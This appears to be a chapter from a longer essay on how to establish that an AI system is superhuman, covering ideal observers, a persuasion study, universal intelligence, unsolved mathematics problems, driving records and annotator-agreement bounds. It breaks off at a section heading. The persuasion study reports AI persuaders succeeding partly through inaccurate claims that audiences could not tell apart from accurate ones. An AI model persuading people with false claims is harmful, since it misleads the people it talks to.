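In perception, even perfect reasoning leads to mistakes, because the evidence is incomplete. Vision researchers handle this with an ideal observer, a theoretical model that does a task as well as the available information permits. *The Brightness of Colour* describes the usual steps. The model calculates how probable the evidence would be under each possible state of the world, combines this with how common each state is, and picks the best answer given how serious each kind of error would be.

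Suppose a dim lamp is on half the time. A detector gives a reading that averages 0 when the lamp is off and 1 when it is on, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to answer "on" whenever the reading is above 0.5, and it is right 69.1% of the time. No person or machine that has only this reading can do better on average, so a score that would look mediocre in most exams is the best possible here. With four independent readings, averaging them halves the noise and raises the limit to 84.1%.

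An ideal observer can also show where errors come from. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that the eye's optics, the spacing of its light-sensitive cells and the noise in their signals all destroy information before the brain can use it. The ideal observer separates errors caused by that loss from errors caused by bad decisions afterwards. This is useful for machines too, because a better model can't recover detail that its camera never captured.

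*Using an ideal observer analysis to investigate the visual perceptual efficiency* built an ideal observer for recognising emotional expressions from a program that stored every image in the experiment. The program compared each picture it was shown with all the stored images, pixel by pixel, and chose the closest match. It made no errors on pictures without noise. The researchers then added noise until its accuracy fell to 58.3%, to estimate the least signal needed for that accuracy. In *Invariant object recognition is a personalized selection of invariant features in humans*, a similar program recognised objects better than people did, so the researchers added noise until it matched human accuracy, about 77% on one set of images and 75% on another.

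These simple matching programs would count as superhuman at their tasks, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they had exact copies of the pictures in memory and no participant did. Ideal performance always depends on what information the observer has.

The method works best for simple, artificial images, because someone has to specify how likely every possible image is under each answer. Nobody can do that for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* objects more fundamentally that the scientist decides in advance what there is to see and counts any other response as an error, although even very simple stimuli are hard to describe conclusively. This is a fair objection to using ideal observers as a general theory of seeing, but it matters less for a narrow task such as detecting the lamp, where everybody agrees on the question.

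### Measured outcomes

Often the simplest standard is whether something happened, such as a patient recovering, a bridge holding or a customer paying. Sometimes the outcome is how other people react. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and human persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people.

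In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The change in attitude is itself the outcome, so the participants are not acting as judges of quality.

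| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still did worse than the AI.

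The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage depended heavily on speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The main result still stands, since nobody will slow these systems down in real campaigns, but this suggests that the AI won by supplying more material rather than choosing its words better. The unrestricted AI made about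 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims closely tracked the amount of persuasion.

The scores are clear, but no one knows what a perfect score would be. The AI moved opinion by about 14 points in the first two experiments. A better persuader might move it by 30, even though some opinions may not change whatever the argument.

A measured outcome can also be a poor measure of what people care about. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and audiences mostly could not tell them apart. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor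 the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign with an election next week would therefore score the same conversation quite differently from one that wants lasting support.

### One standard for every task

The standards so far each cover one kind of task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define a single measure for all kinds. They wanted an absolute scale because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. A relative scale would work badly for machines, some of which could outperform others by orders of magnitude.

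In their framework, an agent acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards. The environment could be a board game, a maze or a stock market, and the rewards define success in it. The total reward is never more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*π* is the agent, *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward it can expect in environment *μ*, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

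The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on it. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits and makes the next number 58.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. Even a crude program that remembers which actions earned rewards scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment compatible with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale. They thought humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is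 specialised for human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random and testing an agent in a sample of them. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, noting that a practical test is not straightforward to build because the measure is computable only in the limit.

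Other critics dispute the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that performance in simple environments almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The most damaging problem is the choice of reference machine, in effect the programming language used to describe the environments. An environment that takes few bits to describe in one language may take many in another. The difference between any two languages has a fixed limit, but a difference of only 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine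 was simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI can perform very badly with other reference machines. For an arbitrary rule of behaviour, they built a reference machine that gives a large weight to an environment where any departure from the rule brings zero reward forever. An AIXI that starts from these weights follows the rule for as long as it expects at least a small reward from doing so, and so never learns that departing from it would not really have this effect. If the rule is a terrible one, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on the original machine. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any behaviour a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score.

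These machines are contrived, but there is no accepted definition of a "natural" machine that would exclude them. Requiring that the chosen machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine only moves the choice to the standard machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI behaves better with added exploration, which makes it try actions that look bad under its starting assumptions. The scores still depend on the weights, however. Universal intelligence is therefore a useful account of what a general standard would have to contain, but it can't be used to determine which of two real systems is more intelligent.

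### People still choose the goals

A sceptic could say that people set all of these standards. People invented poker, picked the Brier score and decided that a donation to Save the Children counts as success. Legg and Hutter describe their measure as "in no way anthropocentric", but someone has to choose its reference machine.

Choosing a goal doesn't limit how well anyone can meet it. People wrote the rules of chess, and the best programs play it far better than any person. A mathematician can state a conjecture without knowing how to prove it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a mathematical version of this point. It replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function, which gives a value to every possible history of actions and observations. An optimal way of acting exists for any such function that is continuous, which roughly means that events in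 the very distant future can change the value only slightly. Whoever picks the function doesn't need to know what the optimal behaviour is.

The reply is weaker when the score depends on a judge's opinion, because a judge can credit only the qualities she notices. The persuasion study avoids this problem because its goal was the audience's reaction. If the goal had been to leave people better informed, their reaction would have been a bad measure, since people who had heard false claims felt they had learned just as much.

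The choice of goal can also decide who wins. The AI beat the debaters when its messages could be any length, but drew when it was limited to human message length and typing speed. People designed both contests and both are legitimate, but a company advertising its chatbot would prefer the first.

### Optimal is not the same as superhuman

If a system gets the best possible score on a task, nobody can do better, but the best people in the reference group may do equally well. A perfect program for noughts and crosses never loses, but neither does any adult who has thought about the game for an afternoon, so the program is optimal but not superhuman.

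A system can also be superhuman without being close to optimal. The best chess programs beat every human player but may still play far from perfectly. Polaris narrowly beat professionals despite its large exploitable weaknesses.

To call a system superhuman, a tester needs some number *B* that no one in the reference group exceeds and that the system does exceed:

*H* ≤ *B* < *S*

A task standard supplies *S* and occasionally *O*, the optimum. *O* can't serve as *B*, because no system can exceed it. Hackenburg and colleagues could have measured how far the AI moved opinion without hiring any debaters, but they would have had no grounds for saying it persuaded better than debaters do.

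The bound on human performance doesn't have to come from a new experiment. A computer that adds ten thousand long numbers correctly meets the standard of arithmetic perfectly, but so does a careful bookkeeper given a few weeks. If the task has to be finished within a second, the computer is superhuman, and we know this without testing the bookkeeper because people can't read ten thousand numbers in a second.

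## What can replace a measured human baseline?

Rough bounds are enough to support a superhuman claim, as long as the lower bound on the system's performance is higher than the upper bound on people's. For example, if the system reads well over five numbers a second, it makes no difference whether a bookkeeper can read three or five.

With a loose bound, we can miss superhuman systems. If we know only that nobody can score above 90 on a test, a system that scores 85 may be better than every living person and still not qualify. The bounds on people and on the system also have to apply to the same task under the same conditions, a requirement that most substitutes for a baseline have trouble meeting. An upper bound on people can come from problems they failed to solve, existing statistics, or the limits of the human body. In fields where nobody works unaided, testers instead compare the system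 with an instrument or another program.

### Problems that people failed to solve

When a system solves a problem that people have tried and failed to solve, their failure serves as the upper bound. How much it tells us depends on how many of them tried. Suppose every serious attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. Then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If we rule out any *p* that would make this less than 5%, we are left with

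*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

After one failure, *p* could still be as high as 95%. After three it could be 63%, after ten 26% and after a hundred 3%.

Nobody keeps count of failed attempts, and they aren't fully independent, since mathematicians learn the same methods and get stuck in the same places. But the formula still shows why solving an obscure problem is weak evidence. Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. AI systems have solved several. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that many of these were obscure, forgotten until the website popularised them, and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. In other cases we know roughly who tried. Human Progress' *First AI Solution on FrontierMath Open Problems* reports that an AI system settled a conjecture from a 2019 paper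 by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to solve it then and in several later attempts. Their failures are good evidence of how hard the problem was for the two of them, but not of how hard it was for the rest of their field.

A few of the solved Erdős problems were famous. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that outside mathematicians checked the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom count this as one of three AI solutions to problems that were already the subject of many papers.

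Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, asked Bloom to pick the most interesting and difficult open problems in advance. He chose 68 conjectures, about a tenth of the open problems, and required that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but this didn't count because it took $405 of computing.

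That third conjecture is number 1 on Bloom's list and dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction known before Astra's result got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any positive fraction of 2ⁿ if the set is large enough. People had had 95 years to find this, on a problem that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", so this is about as good a bound on human performance as we can get from history.

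We can roughly estimate both bounds for Problem 74, which asks about infinite graphs (networks of points and lines). Astra solved it in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each. If we leave out the benchmark run, which was used to select the problem, five successes in five attempts put Astra's chance of success at 55% or more, with 95% confidence. Four independent failures by people would put theirs at 53% or less. Four serious but failed human attempts would therefore be enough to conclude that Astra is better at this problem than the mathematicians who tried it. As before, though, the human attempts may not have been independent. Erdős and the two colleagues who posed the problem with him suspected the opposite of what Astra proved, and anyone who trusted their judgment may have spent months trying to prove something false.

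None of this means that Astra is a better mathematician than people are. People score zero on the 68 conjectures because Bloom left out everything they had solved. Suppose two equally good mathematicians work on the same 1,000 problems, and each solves a random 900. The second solves about 90 of the 100 that the first fails to solve, so on a test of only those 100, the second scores about 90% and the first scores zero. A test of only the problems that the second fails to solve would reverse the scores.

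### Counting the failures

Adamczewski and Bloom repeat four complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture about AI's mathematical successes. Companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost, they don't make clear how much mathematicians guided the model, and the solution may already be partly or wholly in the literature. eWeek reports that OpenAI faced criticism for overstating GPT-5's role in solving other Erdős problems, where the model had found solutions already in print.

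Epoch AI's results show how much unannounced failures can matter. Astra solved two conjectures in the benchmark run, and its total rose to five after Epoch AI gave it further attempts with larger budgets and different software.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
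| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cheapest solutions cost $1,586 in total. But Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, including 172 on problems that Astra never solved, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. A company that reported only the successful attempts could truthfully give a figure 140 times lower than what it had spent. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a cost of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find ten solutions. Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes failed attempts.

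Picking successes from many attempts doesn't make a proof less valid. If the claim is just that a system proved something nobody else had, one success is enough. People also choose which results to publish, and thousands of them may have worked on the same problem. The failures matter when someone claims that the system can usually solve problems of this kind, or can do so cheaply.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released far more results at once, 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They are sorted into 372 groups and contain claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. This time the number of problems attempted was also reported. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and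 the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this isn't quite a success rate, since a group can contain several papers and OpenAI published only the results it thought significant. It also didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help they contained.

With these manuscripts, the bound on the system is often less certain than the bound on people. Many come with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI acknowledged that the others may contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with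 proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, and says that the papers still need independent scrutiny. The mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted on the release have not endorsed the results. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the 722, but that counts only the errors found so far. For now, a proof that passed Lean's checks is good evidence if its formal statement is right, but an unformalised proof of a famous conjecture still needs to be refereed.

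### When people succeed but don't publish

An open problem has no known solution, but the bound on human performance would be wrong if someone had solved it without publishing. A dispute in biology shows how this might happen.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude, its AI model, had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked it to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One copy found a regular series of DNA repeats beside an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern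 resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART. Nobody knows what it does, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. The repeats and a neighbouring protein were new.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He said he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that the group had used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic said its AI had found by itself. Mestre had also uploaded drafts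 of his dissertation to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he suggests that his material reached the model through training or, more likely in his view, that the search relied on much more human knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist not involved in the work, points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, reports that session records show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The records are decent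 evidence about who noticed the pattern, but weaker evidence about who knew that this family of enzymes was a good place to look.

If Mestre is right about his own work, his group had already found the system, so the bound on people fails even if Claude learned nothing from him. Anthropic's reply about earlier publications doesn't contradict this, since he never claimed to have published. The bound on Claude depends on the separate question of how much help it had. If both of Mestre's explanations are wrong, Claude made the discovery independently, but it was the second to do so. It may still have been much faster, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend.

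A similar argument followed in November, when Anthropic reported that Claude had helped show that bacteria and viruses can make vaults, hollow particles previously confirmed only in more complex organisms. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that Mestre said he had been using Claude to develop software for modelling such vaults and found the overlap suspicious. Anthropic again denied any influence. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had recently become an adviser to the project, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's enormous resources. With the same money, a university laboratory might have found them years ago.

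### Records of ordinary performance

Governments and insurers have measured human performance in some activities for decades without calling it a baseline. Driving is the best example. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* says AI-driven cars are already "superhumanly safe" because they get into fewer accidents, but gives no figures. This seems simple to check by comparing crashes per mile driven for people and for driverless cars.

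The first difficulty is that fatal crashes are rare. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death is about e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is 3. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without a death. If there is one death, it has to drive about 474 million. Injuries are much more common, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show that it has a lower injury rate, but fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths.

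Crash rates for people and driverless cars also have to cover similar driving conditions. Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles on motorways and four in cities, and drive half their miles in each, for an average of 2.5. A driverless taxi fleet that works only in cities and has three per million miles looks worse than that average, but its rate is 25% lower than people's rate in cities. If a fleet stays off the road in snow, comparing it with people who drive in snow would unfairly favour the fleet. Reporting also differs, because people may not report a minor crash, such as denting a bollard, that a driverless car's sensors would record. Comparing crashes that set off an airbag is more reliable because both drivers and fleet operators are likely to report them.

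Whether to count crashes that were someone else's fault depends on the claim being made. A driverless car can be hit from behind without doing anything wrong. Manheim worries that we can't distinguish cars that avoid accidents caused by other drivers from cars that don't. Total crash rates capture some of this ability, but counting only the crashes the car caused would miss it. He also notes that driverless cars have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

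Even a perfectly matched comparison is with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. We can't learn much about the best drivers from these records. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. At the invented rate of 2.5 injury crashes per million miles, an ordinary driver has a 22% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. A crash-free lifetime is therefore too common to identify an exceptional driver, and it covers too few miles to show that her true crash rate is lower than a very good machine's. Pooling the records of many professional drivers would help, but it would give that group's average, not a bound on its best member.

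### Limits of the human body

Some limits on human performance are known from physiology, without any records. Nerves and muscles are too slow for anyone to react to an unexpected sound in a hundredth of a second, even with training. A machine that does so is therefore faster than any present or future human. An open problem in mathematics doesn't set this kind of limit, because mathematicians may solve it next year.

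Limits on human reading speed also apply to more interesting work. Goel puts the enzyme search at about 210 million tokens. English text typically has about three-quarters of a word per token, so that is nearly 160 million words, some of which the agents wrote. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 14 months, so no single person could have read the same material in 21 hours.

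But 950 people reading at the same speed could have finished the search in about 11 hours. Whether the search counts as superhuman therefore depends on whether we compare it with individuals or teams. Hiring 950 biologists for a day would be expensive but possible.

A person also doesn't have to work the way the machine does. Yoon and colleagues used a database of 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. Looking at each for one second would take 60 years, but no biologist would try, because ordinary software can search the database for anything she can describe in advance. The advantage Yoon and colleagues claim for Claude is that it also noticed something nobody had told it to look for. A limit on human reading speed can't establish that advantage, because it rules out only one way for a person to make the discovery. A biologist might have made it in a few hours by looking at 50 well-chosen examples.

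Limits on memory have the same weakness. Nobody can remember a million names after hearing them once, but a person with a notebook can write them down. These bounds are most convincing when the conditions rule out such workarounds, as in a conversation where the reply has to come within a second. Anthropic's estimate that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis is a guess about people, not a physical limit, and the company has a reason to guess high. The estimate therefore needs evidence of its own.

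### Rivals that are not people

Forecasters predict next week's weather with computer simulations of the atmosphere, and biologists measure proteins' three-dimensional shapes with X-rays and electron microscopes. Nobody forecasts by looking at the sky or works out a protein's shape by reading its chemical sequence, so hardly anyone cares that an AI system easily beats unaided people at these tasks. It is more useful to test whether the system beats the simulation or the instrument.

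Testers usually judge AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure by comparing them with structures measured by instruments, so AlphaFold can match the measurements but can't beat them on accuracy. It can be far quicker and cheaper. It also depends on measurement, since it learned from data that laboratories had collected over decades.

Weather forecasting allows a fairer comparison because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather. If simulations forecast better than unaided people, and an AI model forecasts better than the simulations, then the AI model also forecasts better than unaided people. This inference holds as long as every comparison uses the same scoring rule on the same days and places. It fails if the simulation beat people on temperature but the AI beat the simulation on wind. It can also fail in games, where a player's style may work especially well against a particular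 opponent. For example, a program that always plays rock beats one that always plays scissors, which beats a child who always plays paper, but the child beats the first program.

The chain of comparisons doesn't cover professionals, however. A meteorologist who has the simulation can always copy its forecast, and sometimes she knows about a local fog that it misses. The simulation's score is therefore a lower bound on hers, but a superhuman claim needs an upper bound. An AI model that narrowly beats the simulation might still lose to the meteorologist who uses it. To compare the AI with her, someone has to score her forecasts too, which means measuring a human baseline.

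In protein design, where the goal is to invent a protein that sticks to a chosen target, a past competition has served as the comparison. According to Anthropic figures reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, 40% of the designs by Claude Mythos Preview worked against one target, compared with 3.7% of those by human entrants in an earlier contest. Laboratory tests determine whether a design works, but 3.7% is an average over all entrants, and the best may have done several times better. The entrants also lacked whatever the field has learned since. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that the company chose extensively studied targets so that it could compare its results with published ones, but this means Claude may have read about designs that worked. Across 15 targets, the share of successful designs ranged from zero to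 90%, so how Claude compares with the contestants depends partly on the target.

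## Can a model be shown to beat the people who wrote its answer key?

For many tasks, the only answer key is a set of labels from people called annotators, who might mark a film review "positive" or a spot on a scan "tumour". If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%, while one that reproduces every label scores 100%.

*TamilEOT* (2026) is a collection of Tamil phone recordings used to test whether a program can tell when a speaker has finished. It estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct, based on one listener's check of 197 clips. A model that scored much higher than that would have to be repeating the labellers' errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so it did not reach this limit.

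Many researchers have also believed that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that make this claim. None of the six cites a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one either. Boguslav and Cohen did find 20 language-processing systems that scored higher than the agreement between annotators.

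Suppose two annotators each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that is always right agrees with each annotator 80% of the time, more often than they agree with each other.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated a model that learned from two annotators who chose their answers partly at random. They measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 0.67 when marked against the annotators, who scored 0.58 when marked against each other. The model did better because it learned which answer was more likely and always gave it.

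But a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other without being more accurate than they are. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated pictures, three people labelled each of 600 images. The human score compares each person with the majority of the other two, while automatic checkers are compared with the majority of all three. Three labels give a less noisy majority, so a checker can score higher than people without being more reliable.

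### Two bounds from agreement

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) showed that agreement rates can sometimes prove that a model is more accurate than its annotators, even if nobody knows the correct answers. The method finds an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If two assumptions hold and the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate.

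Start with the annotators. Let *a*ᵢ be the share of items that annotator *i* labels correctly. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as both are right. Xu and colleagues assume that the annotators' successes are positively correlated, which means that if one annotator is right about an item, the others are at least as likely to be right about it as they usually are. This is plausible because some items are easy for everyone. The chance that both are right is then at least *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ, so

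agreement between *i* and *j* ≥ *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ

Now average both sides over all pairs, including each annotator paired with herself. The right side becomes the square of the average accuracy, so the average accuracy is at most

*U* = √(average agreement over all pairs)

Annotators always agree with themselves, which makes this bound higher than it needs to be. Xu and colleagues call it the theoretical bound and also use a lower, empirical bound that leaves out each annotator's agreement with themselves. The two converge as the number of annotators grows, but the empirical bound can fall below the annotators' average accuracy if they differ in skill. For example, if one annotator is always right and another is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of the items. The empirical bound is then √0.6, or about 77%, which is lower than their average accuracy of 80%.

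The lower bound on the model's accuracy is its ordinary test score, the share of items on which it agrees with the key. Suppose the key is wrong on a share *w* of the items. Among those items, the model is right on a share *r* and repeats the key's mistake on a share *c*. Then

score = accuracy + *w*(*c* − *r*)

Xu and colleagues assume that when the key is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as any particular wrong one. This makes *r* at least as large as *c*, so the model's accuracy is at least as high as its score. Even random guessing satisfies this assumption.

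### An example with three annotators

Suppose that every pair among three annotators agrees on 81% of the items. The empirical bound on their average accuracy is √0.81 = 0.90. The theoretical bound uses nine pairs, three of which are self-pairs:

√((3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81)/9) ≈ 0.935

A model that agrees with the majority label on 92% of the items is above the empirical bound but below the theoretical one.

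The agreement rates come from a sample of items, so luck could explain a small gap. Xu and colleagues handle this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. They add an allowance *t*ᵤ to the annotators' average agreement *U*² and subtract an allowance *t*ₗ from the model's score *L*, so that the bounds just meet:

*L* − *t*ₗ = √(*U*² + *t*ᵤ)

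With *N* items, the confidence that the model is more accurate is then at least

1 − exp(−2*N* *t*ᵤ²) − exp(−2*N* *t*ₗ²)

For the gap between 0.90 and 0.92, two equal allowances would each be about 0.0129. With 1,000 items, the formula gives a negative number, which means no guarantee. With 10,000 items, it gives 93% confidence, and reaching 95% takes about 11,100. This confidence accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that an assumption is false or that the empirical bound is too low.

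Even a valid certificate shows only that the model beats the annotators' average accuracy. If the three annotators are right 99%, 90% and 81% of the time, their average is 90%. A model that is right 92% of the time beats that average but not the best annotator, and it may also lose to a majority vote of the three.

### Pictures, film reviews and sentence pairs

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew the correct answers. They generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes and asked crowd workers which colour or which shape was most common. Each task had 100 pictures and ten workers. The workers were right 83.6% of the time about colours and 54.2% about shapes.

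Both assumptions held. When one worker was right about a picture, another was also right 85.0% of the time for colours and 58.6% for shapes, slightly more often than usual. When the workers' combined answer about shapes was wrong, the stronger of two models was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. The stronger model exceeded both bounds with more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes. The weaker model was only slightly better than people at colours, and the method did not clearly detect its lead.

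This was an easy test of the assumption about repeated mistakes, because the models had learned from computer-generated pictures and had no obvious reason to make the same errors as the crowd workers. Xu and colleagues then applied the method to two language datasets. The task in SST is to rate how positive a sentence from a film review is, on a two- or five-grade scale. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The models all date from 2020 or earlier, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

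| Test | Items | Annotators per item | Empirical bound | Theoretical bound | Best model's score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two grades | 1,821 | 3 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% (StructBERT) | 62% |
| SST, five grades | 2,210 | 3 | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% (RoBERTa with Self-Explaining) | Not certified |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 5 | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% (SemBERT) | 99.99% |

The confidence figures use the empirical bound. If we put the theoretical bound into the same formula, SemBERT's confidence falls to about 70% and StructBERT has no guarantee.

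The models had also learned from labels written by similar annotators, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes. SemBERT's score is only 1.5 points above the theoretical bound. If 3% of the key's labels were wrong and SemBERT repeated all those mistakes, its true accuracy would be 88.9%, which is below the bound.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that it may be wrong to assume each item has a single correct answer. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a lukewarm film review is positive or negative. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. If groups disagree, anyone who claims that a model is more accurate than people has to specify whose answers count as correct.

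### A false certificate

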